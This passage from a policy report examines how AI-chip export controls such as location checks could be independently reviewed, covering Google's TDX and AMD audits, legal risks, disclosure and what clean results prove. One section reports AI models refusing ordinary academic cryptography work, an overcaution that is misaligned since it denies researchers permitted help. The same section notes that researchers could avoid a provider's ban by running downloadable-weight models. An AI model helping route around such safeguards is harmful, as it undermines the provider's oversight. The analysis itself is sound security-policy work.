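| Talks with the designers | What unclear documents mean, and which weaknesses the maker already accepts | Whatever the designers don't know or won't admit |

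A maker doesn't have to grant these kinds of access in order. It might let reviewers question its designers but refuse to show them any source code. Those interviews would still be useful, because designers often know where their product is weak. If a review panel had asked the Clipper chip's designers for a written list of accepted weaknesses, it might have learned about the flaw Blaze found months before it was reported in the newspapers.

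Reviewers also need different amounts of access to test the maker's two claims about a control. They can test resistance to evasion reasonably well with ordinary chips and a realistic budget, since a smuggler would start from much the same position. But they need nearly everything in the table to check that nobody except the declared authority can shut the chip down.

### Google's joint reviews with AMD and Intel

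Google has taken part in the best-documented white-box reviews of this kind of hardware. It rents out servers with AMD and Intel processors and tells its confidential-computing customers that even Google can't read their data, so it wanted to know whether the processors prevented Google from doing so.

The first review covered the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor that acts as the root of trust in AMD's server chips. AMD can keep adding features to the processor's firmware, and Forshaw (2022) warned that a flaw in it could compromise everything the processor manages. Google's security staff worked with AMD's firmware and product-security teams for several months, according to Google Cloud's *Security through collaboration*. Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Google Partner in Unprecedented, EPYC Cybersecurity Effort* reports that Google's staff had access to AMD's source code and found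 19 vulnerabilities. Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues (2022) published the technical details in *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review*.

Google reviewed the security of Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) before the product went on sale. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Intel provided design documents and the source code of TDX's main software components. The two companies tracked problems in a shared system and held regular technical meetings. The reviewers listed 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed ten vulnerabilities.

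In 2025, a second Google team examined TDX 1.5, which had gained almost 35,000 lines of code, mostly to let a protected virtual machine move between servers while it runs. Unlike the 2023 team, this team had a working machine to test on (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*).

| | AMD, May 2022 | Intel, April 2023 | Intel, February 2026 |
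|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Several months | 9 months | 5 months |
| Named authors | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerabilities | 19 | 10, plus 5 changes that added extra protection | 5, plus 35 lesser weaknesses, bugs and suggestions |
| Examples | A memory error in checking signatures, and a leak of secrets from a virtual machine's launch | Untrusted code could run in a highly privileged mode and compromise any protected virtual machine | The server's operator could take over a protected virtual machine completely |
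| Already on sale? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fixes | AMD had released mitigations for all 19 | Intel dealt with all ten before the production release | Intel had patched all five by the time of publication |

The 2023 Intel TDX results show most clearly what inside access adds. Only two of the ten flaws were memory-safety errors, and logic errors were the most common kind, according to SecurityWeek. To recognise a logic error, a reviewer has to know what the code was supposed to do, which is hard to work out from a finished chip. One of the ten flaws was outside Intel's code, and Intel had to correct it in a written guide, according to SoS-VO's *Google Audit Finds Vulnerabilities in Intel TDX*. By contrast, Gu and colleagues worked on the H100 without Nvidia's help. They could count the fields that stayed readable but had to ask Nvidia what they were for.

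Even so, in 2023 Intel withheld from Google the microcode, the hardware design and the source code of MCHECK, a module that checks a server's settings before TDX starts. Aktas and colleagues acknowledged that parts of their review were therefore "based on trust". MCHECK was still closed three years later.

The 2023 team had no test machine, so it did not examine attacks through malicious hardware. It also left the part of the system that signs attestation reports out of scope. TEE.fail later used physical access to steal attestation keys. Aktas and colleagues did record that TDX had no protection against physical replay, in which an attacker puts old data back into memory, and DDRop exploited that gap in 2026. It would therefore be unfair to say that Google missed these attacks, but an official who knew only that "Google has reviewed TDX" would have badly misjudged how well it resists an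 owner with physical access to the hardware.

In 2025, a test machine let Swidowski and colleagues test suspected flaws directly, using tools they built to put protected virtual machines into unusual states. Access to the source code also let them use Google's Gemini model to look for one class of flaw in 97 of the module's functions. The search took about five hours and produced roughly 200 reports, of which 16 were left after three days of sorting. Nine of these described code that Intel had already fixed, and five were new.

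A single review with inside access can miss flaws. Intel also reviewed TDX 1.5 with Microsoft and published a report listing six vulnerabilities. Swidowski and colleagues knew about that work and still found a new way to take over a protected virtual machine, in code that customers were already running. They found no sign that anyone had used the flaws against Google's customers.

Google was able to publish the reviewers' methods, their failed ideas and the limits of their scope in its 84-page 2026 report. Intel also published the source code that the 2023 team had read, which let other researchers continue from there, but it did not publish the microcode. In the latest round, Intel's staff gave technical guidance and passed each finding to the engineers responsible, according to *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026).

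Google's nine-month review of Intel's TDX would be a good model for chip-level controls, but market forces probably won't produce similar reviews. Google is a huge customer with its own security researchers, and it benefits when TDX gets stronger. A cloud company has much less reason to spend nine months strengthening a licence that could switch off its own chips. A university might want to do the work but lacks the buying power to demand access. Somebody with power over the chip maker, most likely BIS, would have to insist that it give reviewers access.

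The reviews also give some idea of the work required. Five people for nine months is at most 45 person-months, about 15 times what ENISA expects for a new smart-card chip, and they spent most of that time reading firmware and documents. A review that included silicon, factories and servers would take considerably more work.

### Legal risks in the United States

If an American university team buys an AI chip and wants to test its location check without asking the maker, the team has four bodies of law to consider.

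**Copyright** comes first, because firmware is a copyrighted work. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act bans people from bypassing a technical measure that controls access to such a work, even on a device they own. If the firmware is encrypted, decrypting it to read it may break this rule. Since 2015 the Librarian of Congress has granted a temporary exemption for good-faith security research, most recently in October 2024 for three years. It applies if:

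- the researchers acquired the device lawfully, or have permission from the computer's owner or operator;
- they bypass the protection solely for good-faith security research;
- they work in a setting designed to avoid harming anyone;
- they use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of device or the people who use it.

The exemption covers bypassing a protection but not distributing tools for doing so. A team could therefore be free to break a protection and publish its findings, but take a legal risk by giving other laboratories the program they would need to reproduce the result.

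**Computer-misuse law** matters less when reviewers test a chip they own, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access without authorisation and owners can authorise their own access. But reviewers would need the operator's permission to send anything unusual to somebody else's server, as a serious test of location verification would require. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research, but a later attorney general can withdraw that policy, and it doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting.

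The Justice Department took its definition of good faith largely from the copyright exemption, and it doesn't fit chip-level controls well. Under that definition, security means protecting a device or its users. A location check restricts the user, and finding a way around it doesn't obviously make the chip's owner safer. A maker's lawyer could argue that such research doesn't qualify. The team could reply that exposing a weak control helps make that class of device more secure. That seems the better reading, but the team would rather not have to defend it in court.

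**Contracts** can prohibit what the law otherwise allows. Nvidia's standard driver licence, like many others, forbids reverse engineering, and an American appeals court enforced a similar ban in *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* in 2003. Trade-secret law does not treat reverse engineering a lawfully bought product as theft. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 goes further and expressly allows people to copy a chip's layout, for example by photographing the silicon, in order to analyse or evaluate it. Reviewers may therefore face fewer legal obstacles when they dissolve a chip's package and examine it under a microscope than when they reverse engineer its driver.

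**Export law** applies mostly to what the maker shares. If an American engineer shows controlled chip technology to a foreign colleague in California, BIS may treat this as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a deemed export. Whether the engineer needs a licence depends on the technology and the colleague's nationality, but US permanent residents are exempt. BIS has also left some AI-chip technology out of the deemed-export rule. Emailing the same technology to a laboratory abroad is an ordinary export.

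These rules don't cover published information or the results of research that a university intends to publish freely. Design files lent under a confidentiality agreement don't qualify for either exclusion, so reviewers with better access face tighter legal limits. A team that works from a bought chip and publishes everything can usually include a doctoral student from China, but a team with Nvidia's layout may have to leave that student out or apply for a licence. Hardware-security groups recruit internationally, so a white-box review could lose some of its best people.

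A maker could remove much of the risk by promising in writing not to sue anyone who tests its controls in good faith, waiving its licence terms for that purpose, and providing a test server that researchers may attack. But it can't waive export law or stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Congress could accidentally create new risks, for instance if the Chip Security Act's tampering clause had no exception for research.

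### How European and British law differ

European law gives lawful users of a program somewhat stronger rights. Under the EU's Software Directive, they may observe, study and test how the program works, and a contract can't take that right away. Decompiling, which means turning a program back into something like source code, is more restricted. The directive allows it mainly to make other software compatible, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors. It is less clear whether reviewers may decompile a program for a security audit that corrects nothing. Britain has kept similar rules since leaving the EU.

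Courts have ruled differently on whether researchers may publish weaknesses in chips. In 2008 the Dutch chip maker NXP tried to stop Radboud University from publishing weaknesses in the Mifare Classic, a chip used in many travel and access cards. A Dutch court refused to block publication, reasoning that any damage came from selling a flawed chip and not from an article about it. In 2013 researchers from Radboud and the University of Birmingham were about to publish weaknesses in a chip that stops thieves from starting cars. They had warned the chip's maker roughly nine months earlier. The High Court in London blocked the paper at Volkswagen's request, partly because the researchers had worked out the secret algorithm from a program of doubtful origin. The paper appeared in 2015 with one sentence removed.

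The London case should worry anyone who reviews chips under similar law. The researchers followed the usual disclosure practice but still lost two years because a company further down the supply chain objected. With a chip-level control, the objection might come from the maker, a cloud company or a government.

Britain's computer misuse law is harsher than American practice. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 was passed without a defence for good-faith research, and the security minister did not say until December 2025 that the government was considering one. Belgium, where part of the DDRop team works, has protected researchers since 2023 even if they probe a system without permission, provided they report promptly to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre, a government body, and get the centre's agreement before they publish.

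### Why coordinated disclosure fits chips badly

In coordinated disclosure, a reviewer first reports a flaw privately to the vendor, then publishes it after an agreed time. Google's Project Zero, the research group that carried out several of the reviews above, normally allows 90 days. This works fairly well for ordinary software because the vendor writes a fix, most customers install it, and the published details then help defenders more than attackers.

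Chip flaws take longer to fix, even when firmware can solve the problem. ETH Zurich researchers told AMD about one flaw in August 2025, and the embargo lifted about eight months later, in April 2026, according to the technology journalist Etiido Uko. AMD had to prepare firmware for three generations of processor, and server makers then had to pass it on. If the flaw is in the circuitry, the maker has to produce a new version of the chip, and customers may keep using the old one for years.

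Sometimes the vendor plans no fix. After another team reported an attack that needs physical access to the motherboard, AMD stated in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigation because the attack was outside its threat model. It still thanked the researchers for coordinating their disclosure. Intel likewise thanked Chuang and colleagues for reporting TEE.fail. Delaying publication can still help in these cases, because it gives cloud companies time to tighten security around their servers, but nobody should expect the product itself to be safer when the embargo ends.

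The vendor's customer may profit from a flaw in a chip-level control, so BIS is the one that needs a warning. If researchers tell only Nvidia, BIS may keep approving exports for months because it is relying on a control that doesn't work. Reviewers should therefore tell the maker and the regulator on the same day, much as staff at Britain's Huawei centre normally did with Huawei and the National Cyber Security Centre.

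If a reviewer tells a government about a flaw, an intelligence agency might want to use it. The US government has an official process for deciding whether to disclose vulnerabilities, and it sometimes keeps them secret. Chinese rules from 2021 require makers to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and restrict what researchers may tell foreigners. States would be reluctant to disclose the flaws most useful to them. A state that wants more computing power would gain most from a flaw that lets an owner escape a licence, while its opponents would prefer one that lets outsiders stop a chip.

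A team might find a way to keep a chip running after its licence expires, one that no firmware update can prevent.

Publishing everything at once would give BIS, every buyer and every other researcher the findings on the same day, but it would also give smugglers instructions. The harm depends on the attack. If the attack needs a $400,000 machine and a month of expert work for each chip, the paper will help few people who couldn't have done it anyway. If it needs only a download, as with Nvidia's mining limiter, publication could quickly make the control useless.

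Delaying disclosure of a flaw makes sense if someone will use the time to respond. The maker might correct the next version of the chip, and BIS could stop granting licences that depend on the control or send inspectors to the riskiest sites. These measures don't require a patch, so they are possible even when the flaw is in the silicon. Without a deadline, though, the maker has an incentive to keep asking for another few months, while people continue to trust a control that is no longer secure.

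Restricted release is a compromise between full publication and secrecy. The team would publish which chips the flaw affects, what an attacker gains, and roughly how much access and money the attack takes, but would give the method only to the maker, the regulator and perhaps a second laboratory. Readers would then have to take the finding partly on trust, and a maker could claim it was exaggerated. A demonstration would make the finding more credible. BIS could give the team ten chips with expired licences, let them work unobserved, and check how many were running a week later.

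For an unfixable flaw, restricted release followed by full publication on a fixed date seems the best of these options. The date could be when BIS stops relying on that generation of chips, with an outer limit of perhaps a year or two. Publication should come sooner if there is evidence that someone is already using the attack. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may help produce such evidence, since from September 2026 it requires makers of digital products to tell authorities within 24 hours of learning that anyone is actively exploiting a flaw.

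### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

A current argument about encryption raises the same choice between publication, delay and restricted release. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Google, privately told the US government that their AI models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It attributed the urgency partly to discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", a weaker claim than the headline of the article that quotes it, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026).

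Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

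Anthropic had chosen differently in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on two algorithms in detail. The company had judged that the attacks did not affect any system in use. So its practice, at least, has been to publish details unless doing so would put someone at risk.

The dispute is more about the research itself than about that practice. The NSA asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography work, and they did, according to two unnamed sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had paused. The agency was also considering security clearances for people who do such work, a first look at important findings, and limits on what commercial users may do. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reports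 that on 8 December the agency denied it was slowing AI down.

One argument for restriction is that replacing encryption across the internet takes years. Even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems. Anyone who learned the method before then could attack any system that had not yet moved. Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the work from the laboratories, which largely police their own security. A pause goes further than secrecy because a finding that nobody has made can't leak. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

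Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts part of this. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, particularly when defenders need time to respond. But she distinguishes caution about disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. People trust an encryption method because many capable researchers have tried and failed to break it. If legitimate researchers stop, adversaries can carry on, and nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

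Her distinction seems right, and the reported timings support it. One of the Reuters sources said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimate that Chinese AI is only 90 days behind American AI. General ability may be a poor guide to code-breaking skill, but if the estimate is even roughly correct, a long pause would use up most of the lead that makes secrecy worthwhile. The argument for temporarily withholding the methods is much stronger, because a replacement already exists and people are moving to it.

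That last condition often won't hold for chips. A bank can switch to post-quantum encryption, which already exists, but a regulator with 100,000 flawed chips abroad may have nothing to switch to except inspections. Delaying disclosure is then less useful. But a flaw in a chip may stay secret longer than a mathematical weakness. Anyone with a strong AI model can look for the same mathematical weakness, while rediscovering a chip flaw takes the hardware, the right equipment and possibly the maker's confidential files. Reviewers who found a flaw only because they had source code therefore have a better case for holding back details than reviewers who found it with a second-hand oscilloscope.

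The dispute could also affect chip reviews directly. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs 2026), Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, reports that AI models have begun refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary academic work that they would have assisted with weeks earlier. On 8 December, he writes, Anthropic barred all its customers from using its models to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography or to attack the design of secure communication protocols. Anthropic expects the ban to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, and still allows people to look for bugs in cryptography code.

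A reviewer who wanted help checking a control's firmware would probably be on the permitted side of that line. The model might not help one who wanted to know, as Sardar and colleagues did, whether a genuine attestation could be accepted for the wrong machine, because that question concerns a protocol's design. Such reviewers make up a tiny share of Anthropic's sessions, so a low overall figure would be weak evidence about them. They could ask for an exemption, or run a model with downloadable weights on their own machines, where Anthropic's safeguards don't apply.

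## Which forms of review find flaws, and what does a clean report prove?

Nobody seems to have put one chip through every form of review and compared the results. The evidence comes from separate cases, with different products and very different amounts of effort. It gives a fair idea of what each form tends to catch and miss, but not enough to rank them. Certification, commissioned review, bug bounties and public challenges all have enough of a public record to compare.

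### Certification

Under Common Criteria, the maker writes a "security target", which sets out what the product protects and against which threats. It then hires an accredited laboratory and normally pays for the whole evaluation. The laboratory studies the design and documentation, usually visits the development site, and then attacks the product. A public certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. A vulnerability-assessment level from 1 to 5 sets how hard the laboratory must try to break the product. The product must withstand attackers with Moderate attack potential at level 4 and High attack potential at level 5.

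Chips from Infineon, one of the biggest makers of security chips, went through this process for about 14 years with a serious flaw. Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security firm, found that an attacker could extract the secret key a chip uses to sign messages. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device people use to log in to websites. Someone with the stolen key could make a working copy of the device. The attacker needs to open the device and have access to it for a few minutes, then spend about a day on computation. Roche thought more engineering could cut the computation to under an hour. The equipment costs €11,000, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*.

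Roche's figure of "about 80 highest-level" evaluations is mostly accurate. In conference slides from March 2025, Roche counts 77 certification reports covering 18 chips, plus 27 maintenance reports, which are shorter checks after small changes. "Highest-level" is a slight overstatement, because the chips that protect a computer's start-up had been certified only at level 4.

Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, switched to its own cryptographic library in May 2024, before Roche published, but owners can't update the firmware on older keys. Infineon had a patch ready by September, though as far as NinjaLab knew it had not yet passed certification. Most affected chip families have since received corrected libraries. Roche lists none for the oldest family, which includes the chip in the YubiKey, and Infineon had made no public statement by March 2025.

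If each of 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would be 0.95^80, or under 2%. Since they all missed it, either each evaluation had almost no chance of finding it or the evaluations weren't independent. Both are plausible. The vulnerable code was in a library that Infineon reused from chip to chip, and evaluators commonly build on earlier results. Roche also believed he was the first to show this kind of weakness in this algorithm, so a laboratory working through known attacks might not have looked for it.

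The laboratories probably had better access than Roche, since they can get special test samples. He had to find a substitute, an old smart card with a similar Infineon chip that let him run his own programs. But he had more time. His project ran from 2022 to 2024 and included an attack that failed, whereas certification testing normally takes a few person-months.

Certification still has some value. Roche himself advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, which still protect them against fake websites. The public record is also one-sided, because it includes flaws the laboratories missed, while any they found and made Infineon fix before certification remain confidential.

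At least one AI chip, Nvidia's H100, already has a different kind of certificate. It has passed FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, at Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia through the process. Physical protection at Level 2 is designed to show signs of tampering, which helps BIS only where somebody inspects the chips.

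### Commissioned review

Large cloud companies have long paid outside experts to audit the hardware they buy. A former Microsoft security chief recalls in an article for the testing firm IOActive (2023) that in-house and outside teams examined each key device and the maker improved it until the report "came back clean", and that Microsoft would not buy the device otherwise. This is a good way to get flaws fixed, but the final report shows only that those reviewers had stopped finding them. Each cloud company also kept its results to itself, so makers went through overlapping audits and smaller customers saw none of the results.

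In October 2023 Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, launched a common scheme called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). One goal, according to the project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, is to overcome the competitive objections that stop makers from sharing source code with reviewers. The maker chooses a reviewer from an approved list, which began with Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group, according to MCADCafe's *Open Compute Project Tackles Data Center Hardware and Firmware Security*.

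To join the list, a firm must submit sample reports, which matter most in the decision. The reports must show that the firm can find vulnerabilities and can justify why one probably doesn't exist. The Open Compute Project warns applicants that the second task takes significantly more work.

Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe how NCC Group carries out a review:

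1. The maker hands over internal design documents, circuit-board layouts and the names of engineers who can answer questions. The reviewer checks the maker's threat model or writes one.
2. The reviewer works through up to three scopes. Scope 1 covers flaws that could compromise a component, Scope 2 covers how components trust one another, and Scope 3 adds physical attacks. Each includes the ones before it.
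3. The maker receives a detailed confidential report, works on the problems and asks for a retest.
4. If the maker requests it, the reviewer writes a short report for publication.

The reviewer does not give a pass or fail grade, and an endorsement covers one product running one version of its firmware. When the maker releases new firmware, the reviewer examines what has changed. This approach would suit a chip-level control well.

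BIS would need to check which scope a review had covered. IOActive (2026) recommends Scope 3 for roots of trust and long-term secrets, which a location check or operating licence would depend on, and would ideally also read the chip's design files. A Scope 1 review of the same chip could be competent without considering whether an owner might attack it with a laser. In one Scope 3 review, NCC Group quickly showed that attacks on a chip's start-up checks were plausible.

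The scheme's main weakness is that the maker controls publication. Kondziela and colleagues state that nothing from a review is published unless the maker explicitly asks. A maker who dislikes the result can keep it private, so the published reports probably over-represent products that did well. The reviewer can refuse to write the short report if the maker has withheld too much information for a proper assessment, but the public wouldn't learn of the refusal either.

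AI chip makers take part in OCP-SAFE, at least to some extent. Bryankel (2023), in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, reports that AMD was among the first to prototype a short public report, on its Instinct MI300X, a GPU that competes with Nvidia's H100. Intel planned to demonstrate short reports combined with attestation, which would let a customer check that a machine was running reviewed firmware. BIS would want to know this too. NCC Group reviewed Caliptra, the open root of trust that Nvidia helped launch, and published its full report. It is unclear whether Nvidia has put any of its own GPUs through the scheme.

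### Bug bounties

In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran its first bug bounty, called FETT (Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering). The targets were experimental processors that were supposed to block common attacks even when the software running on them had bugs. DARPA (2020) described four designs at the launch:

| Design | Developer | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| CHERI | University of Cambridge and SRI International | Every reference to memory carries a limit on what it can reach |
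| Morpheus | University of Michigan | The processor encrypts and reshuffles key code and data 20 times a second, so whatever an attacker learns soon goes out of date |
| HARD | Lockheed Martin | Extra circuits watch the main processor for suspicious instructions |
| Sanctum | MIT | Sensitive programs run in enclaves that even the operating system can't enter |

The teams emulated their processors on reprogrammable hardware in Amazon's cloud, and participants logged in remotely without ever touching a chip. DARPA recruited mainly from the vetted researchers of Synack, a security company, and added an open qualifying contest. Over 500 people registered for the contest and 24 qualified.

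The bounty ran from July to October. According to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021), more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on it and found ten valid vulnerabilities, seven critical and three high-severity. That is about 22 hours per person and 1,300 hours per flaw.

Participants' results varied widely, which these averages don't show. In Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top of DARPA’s hardware bug bounty*, one researcher recounts finding four flaws in Sanctum and two in CHERI, apparently six of the ten. The researcher had read the public source code of both designs and had previously hacked Blu-ray players. If this researcher had not taken part, DARPA might have reported four flaws after nearly the same number of hours, and the processors would have looked much more secure than they were.

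The number of flaws found in each design also depends partly on how much attention it received. The same researcher describes no attempts on Morpheus or Lockheed Martin's processor. A bounty can turn up few flaws in a design because few capable people tried to break it.

DARPA concluded that FETT "successfully proved the value" of the designs. That is a reasonable reading for attacks through software, though ten flaws in four prototypes is not a clean result. Most of the critical flaws came from the way hardware, firmware and operating system interacted, which supports testing a whole system as well as its parts. Most of the reports came from participants who wrote their own vulnerable programs, as DARPA had invited them to do, rather than from attacks on the programs it supplied. A bounty with narrower rules would have missed them. DARPA said in its announcement that four flaws were fixed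 and retested during the bounty, but its summary page lists three.

A similar bounty on a location check would be a good way to test the check's firmware and servers, but it wouldn't test what an owner could do with the chip on a laboratory bench. Nvidia already accepts vulnerability reports through a programme on Intigriti. That programme pays no bounties, although its published rules refer to a bug bounty programme.

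### Public challenges

Raspberry Pi, a company known for cheap computers, released the RP2350 microcontroller in August 2024. The chip costs about a dollar and is meant to run only signed software and keep secrets in a locked memory. Before the launch, the company worked with two well-known hardware testers, Thomas Roth and Colin O'Flynn, according to Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip*. It then offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the memory within a month.

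Nobody had won Raspberry Pi's prize by September, when the company doubled it to $20,000 and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the company eventually received four valid entries. Roth's team at Hextree, which the company had commissioned separately, found another vulnerability. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Security through Transparency*, describe all five attacks, each of which required physical access.

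| Attacker | What they achieved | Reported effort or equipment | Fixed in the revised chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen, independent | Regained debugging access after it had been permanently disabled, and read the secret | Electrical access to the chip | Yes |
| Marius Muench, University of Birmingham | Got the chip to run unsigned code | Several months of work, with many dead ends | Yes |
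| Kévin Courdesses, independent | Got the chip to run unsigned code | A laser system he built on a limited budget | Yes |
| IOActive | Read the memory directly, though only as combined pairs of bits | Semiconductor laboratory equipment, at significant expense | No |
| Hextree, commissioned | Got round the lock on the memory | Specialist fault-injection equipment | Yes |

The company had offered one prize for the best attack, but it paid all four entrants the full prize, a total of $80,000. It also admitted that it had overestimated how well its detectors worked and how costly and complex a laser attack would be.

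The revised chip came out in July 2025, about a year after the original. Raspberry Pi stopped making the old version and withdrew the remaining stock, according to its *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. By then it had sold more than half a million boards containing the RP2350, and the new version doesn't fix those. Raspberry Pi responded to IOActive's attack by promising advice on how to store secrets so that they are harder to recover.

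IOActive's result may matter beyond the RP2350, because the chip uses a standard type of one-time-programmable memory. IOActive believed its method would work on other memories of that type, though it had not tested any. Nvidia keeps the H100's identity key in fuses too. Nobody has shown that the method works on those fuses, but a reviewer could sensibly ask Nvidia whether it would.

In September 2026 the security team of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, defeated the revised chip as well. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes how the team set up a chip according to the contest's rules and recovered a secret from its memory. The attack required physical access, destructive preparation and about $250,000 of laboratory equipment. That amount doesn't show that the fixes made attacks much more expensive,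 because it is only what this team's equipment cost and nobody has established the minimum. Courdesses had already shown that a laser system could be cheaper than the chip's maker expected.

The contest worked partly because an entrant could ruin dozens of RP2350s for less than the price of a meal. AI chips cost $30,000 each, so hobbyists like Cullen and Courdesses couldn't enter a similar contest unless the maker lent them hardware. Nvidia could perhaps put the control's circuitry on a small, cheap test chip, hold the contest on that chip, and have a laboratory check whether any successful attack also works on the full GPU.

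### Comparing the records

| Form of review | Case | Access | Effort | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Infineon's security chips | Confidential design information and test samples | About 80 evaluations in 14 years | All missed one serious flaw. Their own findings are confidential |
| Commissioned review | S.A.F.E. | Internal documents, source code and engineers | Varies by contract | Short reports, if the maker agrees |
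| Bug bounty | FETT | Remote use of emulated processors, with public source code for at least two | Over 13,000 hours | 10 flaws |
| Public challenge | RP2350 | A cheap chip and public documents | About five months, total hours unknown | 4 winning attacks |

The numbers in the last column can't be compared directly, because most findings from commissioned reviews stay private. A commissioned reviewer with source code may well find more flaws than a public contest, as Google did when it found 19 in AMD's security processor. The RP2350 is the most instructive case because the same chip went through several forms of review. Experts tested it before launch, the contest then produced four attacks, and the commissioned team found a different one. Ledger's researchers, whose work was not commissioned, then broke the corrected version.

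For a chip-level control, it would make sense to start with commissioned review, while the design can still change. A public challenge could follow on finished chips, but it would have to stay open for much longer than a month. Certification seems best suited to the routine parts of a design.

### What finding nothing shows

When the first deadline passed in September 2024, Raspberry Pi could truthfully have announced that nobody had extracted the secret in a month of public attack. Within a few months, four entrants had earned the prize by exploiting weaknesses that were already in the chip in September.

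How much a clean result means depends on how likely the review was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a control has a serious flaw. If the reviewers would catch such a flaw 80% of the time and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 17%. If they would catch it 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%.

Nobody knows a review's catch rate in advance, but planting flaws gives a rough estimate. The maker, or better a third party, adds ten known flaws to the copy under review without telling the reviewers, and removes them afterwards. A team that finds eight is probably good at finding flaws of that kind. The result will tend to overstate the catch rate for real flaws, though, because nobody can plant a flaw they haven't thought of, and the dangerous flaws are often of that sort.

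#### Estimating what remains from the overlap

If two teams review the same control separately, the overlap between their findings can also help estimate how many flaws both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose team A finds 8 flaws, team B finds 6, and 3 of these are the same. Team B caught three-eighths of the flaws team A found. If it caught the same share of all the flaws, the total is 8 × 6 / 3 = 16. Together the teams found 8 + 6 − 3 = 11, so about 5 remain undiscovered.

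With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. It would be 24 if the teams had shared 2 flaws, and 12 if they had shared 4.

More seriously, the method assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose a control has 10 easy flaws and 40 hard ones, and each of two teams finds 60% of the easy flaws and 5% of the hard ones. On average, each team finds 6 + 2 = 8 flaws, and the teams share about 3.6 easy flaws and 0.1 hard ones. The estimate is then 8 × 8 / 3.7, or about 17, when there are really 50. The teams' findings overlap mostly because both find the easy flaws, and this overlap makes the review look more complete than it is.

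In the extreme case, both teams have the same blind spot. If neither team owns a laser, the estimate omits any flaws that only a laser attack would reveal, however many there are, because it covers only flaws that teams of this kind could find. Infineon's 80 evaluations illustrate the risk, since a flaw that every laboratory missed would not have appeared in any overlap between their findings.

Conversely, the estimate will be too high if one team studies mainly firmware and the other mainly hardware, because they will share few findings. If a team has read the other's report, as Google's had read about Microsoft's when it reviewed Intel's TDX 1.5, the overlap can't support an estimate, because people avoid repeating known work. The RP2350 attackers found five weaknesses, all different. The formula then gives no finite answer, but if the attackers worked separately, the lack of overlap suggested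 there was more to find.

The overlap estimate is therefore more useful as a warning that flaws remain than as evidence that few do. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, unless the teams had divided up the work, but a low one may only mean that the teams think alike.

#### Counting failed attempts

Suppose 20 teams each try to make a chip appear to be in the wrong country, and all 20 fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)^20. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 13.9%, which is the highest success rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 1% would take about 300 attempts, all of them failures.

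A 14% success rate would be far too high for an export control. If ten smuggling rings tried, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 78%. That ring could then use the method on every chip it owns or sell the method to the others.

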